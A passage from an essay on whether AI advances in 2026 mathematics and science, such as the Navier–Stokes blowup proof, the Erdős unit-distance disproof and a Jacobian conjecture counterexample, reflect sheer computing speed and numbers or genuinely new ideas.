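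Newer models did considerably better than older ones under the same 24-hour limit, so what a system learns in training clearly matters here. But the researchers didn't vary the limit, so nobody can tell whether the models would have found the missing laws with another week. Neither of the two models won in both chemistry and cause and effect, as one should have if speed alone decided the results.

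In a second test, Rowstron and Chadha asked several models to design an alloy from forty ingredients, with a penalty for using many experiments. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and found the best materials. GPT-5.4 ran about 35 and found slightly worse ones. Extra searching helped here because every mixture gets a score, and slightly better mixtures get slightly better scores, which can guide the search. A search for a law that nobody has thought of has no such guidance until somebody states the law.

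### A century of work in 88 hours

The strongest evidence for speed and numbers comes from mathematics, where no one has to wait for experiments and a computer can check each step. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. One agent would need about a hundred years of nonstop work to match those hours.

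Ten thousand agents are closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single fast mind, and we don't know whether one agent would have succeeded in a century. The agents had a great deal of time, but their network had also learned far more mathematics than earlier ones, so we don't know whether 10,000 copies of an older model would ever have succeeded.

People also disagree about where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents quickly carried out an approach that people had already found, rather than finding it themselves as OpenAI's account implies. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released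 their own proof, made with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can develop even without an outside force.

A month after the first proof, OpenAI released papers with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A single prompt can set off a lot of computing, but this was still far less than 88 hours with 10,000 agents. Derek de Solla Price's model of discovery implied that many ideas within everyone's reach stay undiscovered because nobody happens to look for them. The results on the 372 problems look like ideas of that kind, at least for a mind that has read most of mathematics.

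Such reading helped solve another famous problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

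Those tools come from a field well over a hundred years old, so the concepts were available while people worked on the problem. People had missed the right connection between them and a question about points in a plane. A fast human who knew only geometry would first have had to learn or reinvent the number theory. A model that had already learned both subjects still had to find the connection, but its search was much shorter.

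### Ideas that nobody had before

Other results from 2026 are harder to describe as familiar tools applied to a new problem. One is an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every item needs a colour, and each rule says which colour one item must have, given the colour of another. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where hardly any can, unless P = NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof as inventing a "completely new construction".

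The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a map passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

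Whatever found the counterexample must have had a good idea of where to look, because there are too many possible maps to check one by one. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>80</sup> possible maps. A computer that checked a million billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>57</sup> years, and one a million times faster would still need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years.

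Neither result shows that a machine has thoughts people can't express. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a version in Lean, the language behind the MathLib library, so it can be written in the same basic terms as the mathematics there. Its construction is a new chunk built from existing primitives. People could have expressed it before, but they lacked a way to find it.

People have also understood at least some of these ideas after machines found them. An internal Anthropic model proved that two standard problems, finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, can be solved slightly faster than computer scientists had assumed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified the proof and strengthened the result, which they could hardly have done without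 understanding it. Like the grandmasters, they had to start from what a machine had found.

Mathematicians disagree about how far this progress will go without another new idea. The best-known open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After a week of AI results in November, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was not far away. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, also believes that they differ, but he sees no good approach to a proof and doesn't expect people or machines to find a proof in his lifetime. If Fortnow is right, running more agents for longer will not settle the question unless one of them finds a new approach.
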